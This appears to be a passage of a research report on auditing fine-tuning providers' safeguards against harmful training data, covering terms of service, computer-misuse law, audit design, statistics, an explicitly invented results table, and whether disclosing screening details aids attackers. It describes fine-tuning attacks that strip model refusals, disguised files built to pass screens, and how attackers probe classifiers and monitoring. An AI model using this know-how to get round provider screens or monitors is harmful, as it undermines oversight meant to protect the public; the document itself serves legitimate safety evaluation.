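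| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for frontier models | Developer only | Developer only | Nothing specific | Large developers' frameworks are public; developers also file disclosures and incident reports |

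## Legal and contractual limits on outside testing

To test whether a provider's checks work, an outsider has to submit a file those checks are meant to stop. Doing this without permission would probably breach most of these providers' terms. It could also be a crime, depending mainly on what is in the file and how the outsider got access to the service.

### Clauses on testing, bypassing safeguards and benchmarking

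In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". ConductAtlas recorded a newer agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026, but OpenAI has probably kept these words for all customers, because it used them in a version for US government buyers approved on 30 April 2026. The clause clearly covers a disguised training file like the one Halawi and colleagues used, which is meant to get past OpenAI's screen. It arguably doesn't cover a file of openly harmful examples if the screen rejects it, since nothing has been bypassed.

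In early October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* also prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". An auditor with OpenAI's written permission presumably wouldn't break this rule. A new edition took effect later that month, so the auditor should check that the phrase is still there. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the main agreement where the two conflict but contain no exception for safety research.

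Together AI bars customers from attempts to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of the Services" or breach their security "without proper authorization". The last phrase may apply to both prohibitions or only to the second. A missing content check also may not count as a "vulnerability", which usually means a security flaw. Together's ban on "competitive analysis or benchmarking" is harder to avoid because a comparative audit looks a lot like benchmarking, though a university researcher could argue that the ban is aimed at Together's competitors.

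Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to use its services "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". ConductAtlas quotes the same words from Fireworks AI's terms, and the rest of the sentence matches too. This is probably a stock clause aimed at commercial rivals, but it would still apply to a safety audit. Thinking Machines does expressly let customers evaluate the performance of models on its services, so an auditor has a stronger contractual basis for testing whether a tuned model gives harmful answers than for testing whether Tinker screens training files.

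Thinking Machines also forbids customers from hiding their identity. An auditor who used a false name to see how Tinker treats an ordinary customer would break that rule even if the data were harmless.

Courts don't always enforce benchmarking bans. In 2003, a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its approval. The court found the wording misleading, so the case doesn't invalidate such bans in general.

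AWS and Google Cloud have historically had more permissive standard terms, which let customers publish benchmarks if they include enough information to replicate the tests and allow the provider to benchmark their products in return. Microsoft has long published rules that let Azure customers test the security of their own systems. None of these terms or rules clearly allows an auditor to upload prohibited training data, and Google's ban on manipulating its models may forbid it.

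| Provider | Testing the service | Bypassing safeguards | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" prohibited in October 2025 | Prohibited | No ban in the May 2025 list of restrictions |
| Together AI | Vulnerability testing prohibited, at least without authorisation | Breaching security measures prohibited without authorisation | Prohibited |
| Fireworks AI | Needs checking | Needs checking | Prohibited, according to ConductAtlas |
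| Thinking Machines Lab | No specific ban, but customers may not compromise the service's security | Bypassing limits on access or use prohibited | Prohibited |

Microsoft, Google and AWS have no rows because their current testing clauses still need checking.

Customers who are allowed to test a service may not be allowed to publish the results. Thinking Machines treats its services as confidential information, which customers must protect for five years after the contract ends unless it is already public. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars both parties from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Together forbids customers to use its name without consent, which, read literally, would stop them from publishing an audit that names the company.

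### What a breach can cost

The most likely consequence of testing is losing the account, because the test is designed to set off the systems that detect misuse. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its terms, without warning if necessary. Together AI promises to take reasonable steps to give written notice first. Fireworks may close an account without notice or cause, according to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*.

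A suspension can also affect colleagues, because organisations that share an OpenAI account with their affiliates also share a workspace and organisational ID. A university lab would do better to open a separate account in its own name.

US government bodies get better terms from OpenAI. Their version of the agreement doesn't list a simple breach as grounds for suspension, though OpenAI can still act on a credible risk of harm.

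A claim for damages is much less likely, because a provider that catches a test file has lost little and a lawsuit would draw attention to the audit. OpenAI responded to Zhan and colleagues' attack by adding filters, but the team was cooperating with the company, so this is only modest reassurance. The risk would be higher if a harmful model leaked and someone used it.

OpenAI, Together and Thinking Machines all cap liability for most claims at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An auditor who had spent $2,000 with each company in that period would normally owe each of them no more than $2,000. But all three lift the cap for wilful misconduct, and a company could argue that a deliberate attack on its safeguards qualifies.

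OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab also lift the cap for indemnities, which are promises to cover losses from certain claims. OpenAI's customers must cover claims by third parties, such as someone defrauded with the help of a tuned model. Thinking Machines' customers must cover "all losses" from a breach, which could be read to include the company's own losses. Under Together's terms, the company indemnifies its customers but does not require them to indemnify it.

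### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, but they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the CFAA when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. People exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and the officer had only used a permitted part for an improper purpose.

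By that reasoning, a customer who uploads a prohibited file in the normal way has probably breached a contract without committing a computer crime. However, the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, as a technical barrier can.

The risk is higher after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An auditor who opens a new account after being banned could be in a similar position.

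In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. It doesn't prevent companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws. It is also unclear whether a fine-tuning service that accepts harmful data has a "security flaw" as the policy uses the term.

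Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 rejected one proposed for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Copyright Office had recognised the value of such research but concluded that the obstacles to it came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The decision didn't make AI safety testing illegal, and a separate exemption for security research remained in place.

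The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has traditionally had no specific defence for good-faith researchers. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021, so auditors should check for changes. In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. According to its introductory text, breaking terms of service alone shouldn't lead to criminal liability. National laws vary, so an auditor needs legal advice for each country involved.

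### Material to keep out of any test

Private auditors can't legally hold images of child sexual abuse, even for research. US federal law has a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it doesn't cover building a test set. Auditors therefore can't test a provider's screening with real images, and can only ask the provider how it tests the screening itself. Written or computer-generated material may also be illegal, depending on the country.

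An auditor who plans to tune an image model needs to check whether the law restricts the tuned model as well as the training data. In 2025, for example, the UK government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse images.

Testers may not use classified information or export-controlled technical data without government authorisation. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also bans any input that needs an export licence. For tests about weapons, question sets that are already public are therefore usually safer. Invented personal records are safer than real ones, because using real ones could break privacy law and the hosts' rules on sensitive data.

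### Safe harbours and bug bounties

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer two protections to researchers who test their services in good faith under stated rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to ban their accounts. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could help decide which researchers qualify. A fine-tuning audit needs both protections, because a promise not to sue is little help if the provider closes the researcher's account after rejecting the first file.

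Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further by recommending a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection and a broad scope, and a way to send each report to every company it affects. The last proposal would suit fine-tuning, since Murphy and colleagues got three providers to accept harmful data.

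OpenAI has several channels for researchers, but none clearly covers fine-tuning. In a 2024 copy of its bug bounty rules, which offer rewards for reporting flaws, OpenAI promised a safe harbour for vulnerability research done under its guidelines. Its policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses", which OpenAI wants researchers to report elsewhere.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* lists its focus areas as risks from AI agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and the integrity of accounts and the platform. A harmful training file that passes screening could be a serious safety risk, but it doesn't obviously fit any of these areas. An auditor should get a written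 answer from OpenAI on whether such a file is in scope before relying on the programme.

Anthropic's and Google's 2025 bounties also had a different focus. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. Google's new bounty covered AI products but excluded jailbreaks and harmful content.

Thinking Machines' safety research grants may be a better way to test Tinker. But a grant of credits doesn't by itself waive the ban on benchmarking, so an applicant should ask for a waiver in the award letter.

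### Why providers restrict testing

The contracts don't include reasons for their restrictions. One likely reason is that a provider can't tell a customer's purpose from a dataset, so anyone caught breaking them could claim to be doing research. Researchers can address this concern by identifying themselves and describing the test in advance.

A successful test creates a harmful model. The auditor can reduce the risk by leaving the model on the provider's machines and deleting it after a fixed period. Testing also takes staff time, which a cap on the number of jobs would limit.

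A provider may also worry that a competitor will publish a slanted comparison. That doesn't justify banning all benchmarking, because requiring tests to be replicable would discourage unfair comparisons. A better reason for restrictions is that researchers are hard to tell from criminals. This supports requiring permission to test, provided that the provider answers requests.

### From reading the terms to handling a refusal

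An auditor should first save dated copies of the main terms, the usage policy, the base model's licence and any bounty or disclosure rules. One company's permission may not be enough. Thinking Machines Lab is not a party to the terms for other developers' models, so it can't waive Qwen's licence. A test of Claude tuning on Bedrock may need approval from both AWS and Anthropic, because Anthropic's usage policy also applies.

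The next step is to ask for written permission. OpenAI says its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy explains how to request authorisation for testing, so that policy is a good place to start with OpenAI. The request should specify the kinds of data, the number of jobs, the dates, and what will happen to the tuned models. The tester should also ask for the right to publish, and for a promise that the provider won't suspend the account or bring a claim over the agreed tests.

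An email from a support worker probably isn't enough to authorise outside testing. Together AI recognises a waiver only if both parties agree to it in writing. OpenAI's signed order forms take priority over its general agreement, so permission could go in an order form. With Thinking Machines, it could go in an enterprise agreement.

If the request names the test account, the provider could treat that account's jobs differently. But if the provider doesn't know which account to protect, its automated systems may suspend the account. One solution is to give the account details only to the provider's legal team, which agrees to step in after a suspension and not to tell the staff who run the checks unless one occurs.

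Ethics and legal review should come before the first upload. If a university ethics board decides that a test without human participants is outside its remit, a small independent panel can review the risks instead. A lawyer should check the dataset, the permission letter and the law in each relevant country. The auditor's institution also needs to approve any indemnity, since it may have to pay.

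Before sending a request, the auditor should decide what to do if the provider refuses or doesn't reply by a stated deadline. The auditor can still compare the provider's public documents and publish the date and outcome of the request. Tuning the same open-weight model outside the provider's service would show whether the dataset removes the model's safeguards, but not whether the provider would have stopped the job. A test with only harmless files would avoid the rules on prohibited content, but would still need permission where the terms ban benchmarking.

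Testing after a provider has refused permission is a decision for the institution and its lawyers, because it would be hard to claim later that the breach was accidental. Using a false name would add deception to the breach, and after a ban it could also weaken any defence based on *Van Buren*.

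## Designing a comparative audit

To compare providers fairly, an auditor would submit the same training files to each one and record what it does with them. The published attacks on fine-tuning services didn't do this, but researchers who study content moderation have sent identical material to several companies.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech, including OpenAI's, Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted the same 20 false election adverts to Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.*, TikTok approved 90% of them, YouTube rejected them all, and Facebook's results fell in between.

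### The question

This audit tests whether a provider refuses openly prohibited training data, and at which control point. It excludes disguised files because they would test how well a screen resists a skilled attacker, and the auditor would have to build an attack to make them. Openly prohibited files are the easiest for a screen to catch, so a provider that accepts them has a clear gap. A provider that rejects them may still miss harder cases.

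The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, UK government guidance for developers of advanced models, recommends starting with a testable requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. For fine-tuning, a ban on threatening people could become "a file made up of threats must not produce a model the customer can use".

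The institute expects developers to write these requirements themselves. An outside auditor has to write them for the provider and should say so in the results, because a provider that bans threats hasn't necessarily promised to screen for them.

### The test files

The prohibited files should contain material that every provider in the audit bans and that would do little harm if it leaked. Threatening messages to invented people are a good choice because the published rules or harm categories of OpenAI, Microsoft, Thinking Machines Lab and Together AI all appear to cover them. Fake product reviews are also low-risk, but they don't fit any of Microsoft's four categories, so the auditor should report results for them separately.

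Each file should make its purpose explicit, for instance with an instruction that the model's job is to threaten people. Every example should fit that purpose, because a screen like OpenAI's may pass a file with only a few bad examples. The files should contain nothing about making weapons, drugs or malware, because such material would add danger and isn't needed to answer the audit's question.

If a provider cooperates, the auditor could also test its screening with a harmless stand-in. Antivirus products have long treated the EICAR test file, a short and harmless string of text, as a virus for this purpose. Fine-tuning providers could agree on a similar marker. It would show whether a screen is running and what happens when it finds something, but not whether it can detect a real threat.

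Fine-tuning on low-risk data can still produce a risky model. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, so a model trained to write threats might also help with something worse. The auditor should therefore leave the tuned models on the provider's machines and prompt them only about the topic of the training file. To test only data screening, the auditor can set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, close to zero. The provider then receives the full file, but the model barely changes.

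Every prohibited file needs a harmless partner from a sensitive field so that the audit can measure false rejections. The partner might train a classifier to label threats, as Ayala's organisation may have wanted to do, or contain crime fiction or advice for victims of harassment. In some pairs, both files can contain the same requests for threats, with answers that comply in one file and decline in the other. A provider that rejects both is probably reacting to the prompts alone.

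The results from Hartmann and colleagues show why an audit should include harmless inputs. On a set of long public comments, a test that used only hateful comments would have ranked Google's service first of the five, because it missed only 1.8% of them. But it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments, while Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful comments and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones.

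A blocked model is harder to interpret than a rejected file. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a paper on comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, points out that harmless data can also weaken refusals. A provider may therefore be right to accept a harmless file and then block the tuned model. If the base model is open-weight, the auditor can repeat the training privately and test the result.

Egler's instructions to an AI auditing agent include useful questions for that test: whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific and convincing, and whether it responds harmfully to harmless requests. For a closed model, the auditor usually can't repeat the training and should record the block as "unclear".

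Half the files could come from public research datasets, such as the four that Hartmann and colleagues used. This saves work and makes the audit easier to check, but a provider may have trained its screen on the same text. The auditor should write the other half from scratch and compare the two sets of results.

### Keeping conditions the same

The cleanest comparison is between hosts that tune the same base model. In November 2026, Fireworks AI offered training on Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, and both models also appear in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. The two services work similarly. Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs in which it runs the whole process from an uploaded dataset, so customers now write their own training loops, as they do on Thinking Machines' Tinker.

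OpenAI and Microsoft have also offered some of the same base models, including GPT-4o, but an auditor would need to act soon because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. An auditor without an account that can still create fine-tuning jobs would have to leave OpenAI out or ask it to take part.

If providers use different base models, their data screening results are still roughly comparable because each provider screens the same file. Results for blocked models are less comparable because the same file may weaken one model more than another.

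A provider may also retire a base model during the study. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including six versions of Llama. The auditor should choose a model with no announced retirement date and ask the provider how much notice it gives before retiring one.

The file format, number of examples and training settings should be the same for every provider, and so should the accounts, including their age, country, payment method and past spending. In the Facebook test, Facebook approved 20% of the Spanish adverts in the first round and 50% two days later, but the researchers had also switched accounts and moved from the UK to the US. The account, the country or chance could explain the change.

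The auditor can also record what each provider asks when someone opens an account. This costs nothing and provides direct evidence on customer vetting.

### Unannounced, agreed and provider-run tests

An unannounced test comes closest to an ordinary customer's experience. In the election tests, Cybersecurity for Democracy and Global Witness used dummy accounts and didn't declare the adverts as political. A similar test of a fine-tuning service would probably breach most providers' terms.

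Testing with consent removes most of the legal risk, but the provider may treat the auditor's account differently. To reduce this risk, the agreement can specify that only the provider's legal team will know which account is the auditor's. It can also permit testing at any time within, say, a three-month period, so that staff can't prepare for a particular week.

In a provider-run test, the provider submits the files and an outsider checks the work. The AI Security Institute recommends involving third parties, either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The provider may be able to test sensitive material that an outsider shouldn't handle, and it can see which check was triggered. But it could choose easy files or adjust its screen before the test. To prevent this, the outsider should write the files, release them only on the day of the test, and then inspect the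 complete logs rather than a summary.

Consent with a hidden account is the best of the three arrangements for comparing providers. Provider-run tests can usefully cover subjects the main audit avoids. An auditor shouldn't rank results from different arrangements together, because a difference between two providers might only reflect how each was tested. The report should also name any provider that refused, since companies with weak screens have more reason to decline.

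### Registering the plan and ordering the jobs

Before the first upload, the auditor should register the plan with a public archive that records the date and can keep the plan sealed until the results are ready. The plan should specify the files, the number of jobs, how outcomes will be coded and when testing will stop. Otherwise an auditor could keep changing a file until a provider accepted it, or leave out an awkward result.

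The plan also needs a rule for technical errors. One option is to resubmit a job once after a technical failure but never after a content refusal. The auditor should save every message, because other signs of why a job failed can be ambiguous. Together AI, for example, refunds failed jobs whether the file was invalid or the company was at fault, so a refund doesn't identify the cause. However, it estimates a job's price only after the file passes validation, so an estimate is evidence that the format was acceptable.

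The auditor should submit prohibited and harmless files to each provider in random order. If all the prohibited files went first, the provider might become suspicious of the account and reject harmless files it would otherwise accept. If a provider suspends the account partway through, the auditor should record the suspension as a result and count the remaining files as untested, not as refusals. The auditor should then stop testing that provider unless it agrees to reopen the account.

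The auditor should then repeat some jobs on later dates. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in spring 2024, repeated them that summer and got consistent results. Global Witness's tests of election adverts on TikTok gave less consistent results. TikTok approved all 16 prohibited adverts aimed at Ireland before the 2024 European elections, but rejected a set of prohibited adverts in a later test before the UK election. TikTok may have improved or treated the two countries differently.

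A practical schedule starts with 40 prohibited and 40 harmless files, then repeats ten of each after about one month and again after about two, for a total of 120 jobs per provider. The repeats are too few to detect a small change, but they should reveal whether a provider has switched a screen on or off.

### Recording outcomes

The outcomes below are ordered roughly from the earliest response to no response. The third column is needed because Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training* describes a service in which customers send batches from their own program without first uploading a dataset.

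| Outcome | In an ordinary job | With a customer-written training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Upload refused | The provider rejects the file because of its content | There is no upload step |
| Job stopped | The job fails before training ends, with a content reason | The provider refuses a batch or closes the session |
| Model blocked | Training ends but the customer can't use or download the model | The customer can't get answers from a saved version or deploy it |
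| Answers filtered | The service withholds an answer from the tuned model | The same |
| Account action | The provider warns, suspends or closes the account | The same |
| No response | None of these happens during the waiting period | The same |

The auditor counts each job once, under its earliest outcome, and notes any later ones. They should count any content-based refusal, whatever category the provider gives, because providers categorize harms differently.

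To check for filtering, the auditor sends each tuned model the same 20 prompts on the topic of its training file. A filter usually produces a visible sign, such as an error code or a notice from the service. If the model itself declines in ordinary text, the auditor records "no response", because the provider has taken no action.

The waiting period matters because some reviews are slow. YouTube rejected half of the false election adverts within a day and the rest over the next few days. For a fine-tuning audit, two weeks is a reasonable minimum wait, and the models stay private throughout.

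### How many jobs the audit needs

Suppose one provider accepts 50% of prohibited files and another accepts 80%. Auditors usually want no more than a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of jobs needed at each provider is then

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.5 and 0.8, this gives

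n = [1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.640]² ÷ 0.09 ≈ 38.5

so the audit needs 39 independent jobs per provider. Telling 70% from 80% would take about 294, which is why the audit should look for large differences. More providers also mean more comparisons and more chances of a false alarm. Four providers make six pairs, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement from 39 jobs to about 60.

Meta objected that the Facebook results came from "a very small sample of ads". That is fair for the change from 20% to 50%, which was from two adverts in ten to five in ten. But TikTok approved 18 of 20 adverts and YouTube approved none, a gap far too large to put down to chance.

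A run of acceptances doesn't prove that a provider never refuses. If it really refused 10% of prohibited files, the chance that 30 independent files would all get through is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. After 30 acceptances and no refusals, the auditor can therefore say only that the true refusal rate is probably below about 10%.

These figures assume independent jobs, and jobs judged by the same classifier can easily fail that assumption. A classifier tends to treat similar files alike. If it has never learned to recognise threats written as poems, it will pass every such file, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. If m similar files form a group and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

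effective number of jobs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between results within a group (ρ) is 0.5, forty files written as eight groups of five provide only about as much information as 13 independent jobs. The auditor should have several people write the files separately, using different situations and styles, and treat variations on one file as a single group.

Human review can create the same problem. TikTok said its systems had correctly flagged all 16 Irish adverts, but a moderator then approved them by mistake, according to Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability to detect election disinformation*. If so, the 16 apparent failures came largely from one person's error.

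Even 40 varied files test only the screen in use that week. If the provider later changes its threshold, all 40 results may be out of date. Auditors can address this by running later rounds, not by adding more files.

### What it would cost

Computing for the audit is cheap. A job that makes three passes through 50 examples of 300 tokens each trains on 45,000 tokens, so 120 jobs use 5.4 million. Tinker and Fireworks both charged $4.103 per million training tokens for Qwen 3.8 27B in November 2026, so 120 jobs would cost about $22 at each provider. Generating 20 short answers from every tuned model would add roughly $4.

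Together AI has a $4 minimum for most jobs, so 120 jobs would cost at least $480 if they all ran. It charges separately, by the minute, for hosting a tuned model. If its rate were close to the $8 an hour that Fireworks charges for one H100 processor, 15 minutes of testing per model would add about $240.

Reinforcement jobs cost far more than supervised jobs. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, so 120 jobs of 15 minutes each would cost $3,000. This is one reason to use supervised jobs. Another is that a supervised file contains the prohibited answers in plain text, so a provider can't reasonably argue that they were hard to find.

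Most of the budget would pay for people's time. Writing 4,000 examples (80 files of 50) would cost about $13,300 at five minutes each and $40 an hour, or half that if half the files came from public datasets. Legal and ethics review would cost extra, but the same files could be used for every provider.

### Deleting the models and telling the providers

The auditor should delete every tuned model once the waiting period ends and keep only the files, messages, job numbers and scores. Deletion can take more than one step. On Fireworks, for example, deleting a training session doesn't delete the model versions saved during it. Versions saved so that training can resume remain available for about 30 days, so the auditor should avoid saving any. The auditor should also delete any deployed models and ask Fireworks to confirm when the remaining copies are gone.

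Downloads are a bigger risk because deleting a hosted model would not delete downloaded copies or their backups. The auditor can record whether the service offers a download without downloading the model.

Each provider should receive its own results before publication, with the job numbers and at least 30 days to reply. A provider that accepted every job should hear sooner. The auditor can ask which check acted on each job, since outsiders often can't tell. Outsiders learned only from TikTok's reply that its automated systems might have worked. The auditor should publish such explanations but label them as the company's own and unverified.

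### A sample set of results

All the figures below are invented. They show the first round for three imaginary providers, each of which received 40 prohibited and 40 harmless files.

| Provider and files | Upload refused | Job stopped | Model blocked | Answers filtered | Account action | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prohibited | 0 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| A, harmless | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
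| B, prohibited | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| B, harmless | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| C, prohibited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Provider A stopped 20 prohibited files before anyone could use the model, and B stopped eight. Both received the same files, so the auditor can look at the ones they treated differently. Suppose A alone stopped 14 files and B alone stopped two. If the two providers were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about four times in 1,000.

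A's stricter screen also stopped or blocked ten harmless jobs, compared with one at B. One of A's ten was a blocked model, and blocking it may have been justified. A hospital or a content-moderation company might reasonably prefer B.

B makes up much of the difference by filtering answers. Counting every kind of response, A acted on 23 prohibited files and B on 20. But if B lets customers download their models, the 12 models whose answers it filtered could run elsewhere without any filter.

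Provider C let every job run and closed the account 12 days later. An auditor who stopped watching after a week would have recorded 80 cases of "no response". The closure shut down the harmless models too, so it doesn't show whether C can tell the two kinds of file apart. It also prevented the later rounds.

### Ways the results can mislead

| Problem | Effect on the results | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
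| Special treatment of known researchers | The provider looks stricter or more lenient than it is for ordinary customers | The same file gets a different result from a partner's account, or takes much longer to review |
| Delayed review | A provider that acts late seems not to act at all | Blocks or suspensions arrive days after a job is accepted |
| Policy change during the study | The results mix two different systems | Many repeated files change outcome between the same two dates, or the saved policy no longer matches the current one |
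| Familiar test data | The screen looks better than it is | The provider refuses far more of the public files than the new ones |
| Technical faults | Failures look like refusals | Harmless and prohibited jobs fail at similar rates, without a content reason |
| Lawful permissiveness | A provider looks careless for allowing what its rules allow | The accepted files are mostly on topics its policy doesn't ban |

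TikTok said that four prohibited election adverts had passed only "the first stage of moderation" and never ran (Fortune, 2024). A tester who withdraws an advert before it runs can't find out whether a later review would have caught it. A fine-tuning audit can avoid this problem by using the models privately for the full two weeks.

If a provider changes its policy between rounds, for example by starting to refuse threats, the change may be a useful finding rather than a flaw in the study, because buyers will want to know about it. The auditor should report the rounds separately rather than average them, because an average would describe a service that never existed. The AI Security Institute gives the opening of a fine-tuning API as an example of a change that calls for new tests of a model. A new base model or a rewritten usage policy would be a good reason to repeat this audit.

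Scoring lawful permissiveness needs the most care, because it requires judging what providers ought to refuse. A provider may legally let novelists train a model on violent fiction, and some customers will choose it for that reason. The main score should therefore use only files that every provider's own policy prohibits. The auditor can publish results for other topics beside each provider's policy wording on them, so that buyers can see, for example, which providers allow violent fiction and which refuse it.

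## Whether publishing details helps attackers

Providers have a strong argument for withholding their test prompts and details of the classifier that screens training data, since publishing these could help attackers get past the safeguards. The argument is weak for basic facts, such as whether a provider screens training files at all, because attackers can easily find those out, while honest customers often can't.

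### Five levels of detail

| What the provider reveals | What an attacker gains | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a check exists | Knows which providers to avoid | Buyers can compare providers, and regulators have a statement to hold them to |
| The categories of harm it covers | Hints about topics the check may miss | Customers can see which of their own risks they need to test for |
| How well it performs | A rough idea of how many attempts to expect | Buyers can weigh protection against false rejections, and researchers can follow changes over time |
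| Its thresholds | A limit to stay just under | Customers near the limit can adjust their data, and regulators can judge whether the limit is sensible |
| The classifier or test prompts | A private copy to practise on | Researchers can look for flaws and repeat the provider's own tests |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for what AI companies tell outside evaluators. The lowest level is a list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and the types of incident the company tracks. The middle level adds performance figures and thresholds, and the highest adds direct access to classifiers and sets of adversarial prompts.

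Providers should decide separately whether to publish performance figures and thresholds, because thresholds are more useful to attackers. An attacker who knows the threshold knows how much harmful material a file can contain without being flagged, but can't work out which files get through from a catch rate of 90%.

OpenAI stops at the second level, publishing its categories but not its thresholds. It evidently considered the categories safe enough to publish. It may have withheld the thresholds because it considers them dangerous to publish, or because it wanted to avoid arguments with customers or comparisons with competitors.

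*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy, and a buyer can do the same. The share of harmless files that a screen wrongly rejects could embarrass a provider but would hardly help an attacker. If a provider withholds that figure for security reasons, the buyer should ask how an attacker could use it.

### Why a classifier isn't a cipher

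The best-known argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. After a leak, a short key is much easier to replace than a whole cipher. Security engineers often shorten the idea to "no security through obscurity".

The principle fits classifiers less well. Someone who knows the design of a good cipher still has to guess the key from an enormous number of possibilities. A classifier has no key, and it makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Anyone with a copy can search for those mistakes in private, without paying for fine-tuning jobs or risking having their account banned.

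*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives an example from Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news articles. When Grover's developers used the detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

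*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models in general. It says defenders learned much of what they know from research on open-weight models, but argues that transparency helps attackers more than defenders overall. It also says that finding a vulnerability depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use.

A fine-tuning provider can still apply part of Kerckhoffs's idea by keeping secret whatever is easiest to replace. Test prompts are a good candidate, since the provider can publish how it writes them and write new ones every month. A threshold is also easy to change, but it is a worse candidate because it has few plausible values and moving it changes how many honest customers the provider rejects.

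Naming a classifier can reveal more than the provider intends. If the provider screens data with an unmodified public model such as Llama Guard, anyone who knows the name can download a copy. The provider could publish the classifier's categories and error rates without naming it.

### What attackers learn by trying

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire asks when hiding a defence works. His main example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder but not the friends who hear about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from an attempt and can't tell others what they learned. Firewalls meet none of these conditions. Swire reports that US military computers faced more than 10,000 attacks a month.

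Data screening is like Swire's pit, because a rejection reveals that the screen exists. Monitoring is more like Swire's hidden camera, because someone can use a tuned model for weeks without learning what the provider is watching for. Providers therefore have a better security reason to hide the details of monitoring than those of screening. Customers still need to know that monitoring takes place, since it affects their privacy.

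An attacker can find out whether a provider screens data by submitting one plainly prohibited file. On Tinker, a job the size of those in the sample audit would cost about 18 cents. An honest buyer usually can't run this test without breaching the provider's terms. A provider that doesn't disclose whether it screens data therefore withholds that information mainly from people who follow the rules.

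Some experimental evidence suggests that even this basic fact can help attackers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attacks that alter images so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker practises on one model and then attacks another. On one set of images, the best attack on defended models lowered their accuracy by 17.19 percentage points if the attacker had practised on a defended model, compared with 4.61 points if the attacker had practised on an undefended one.

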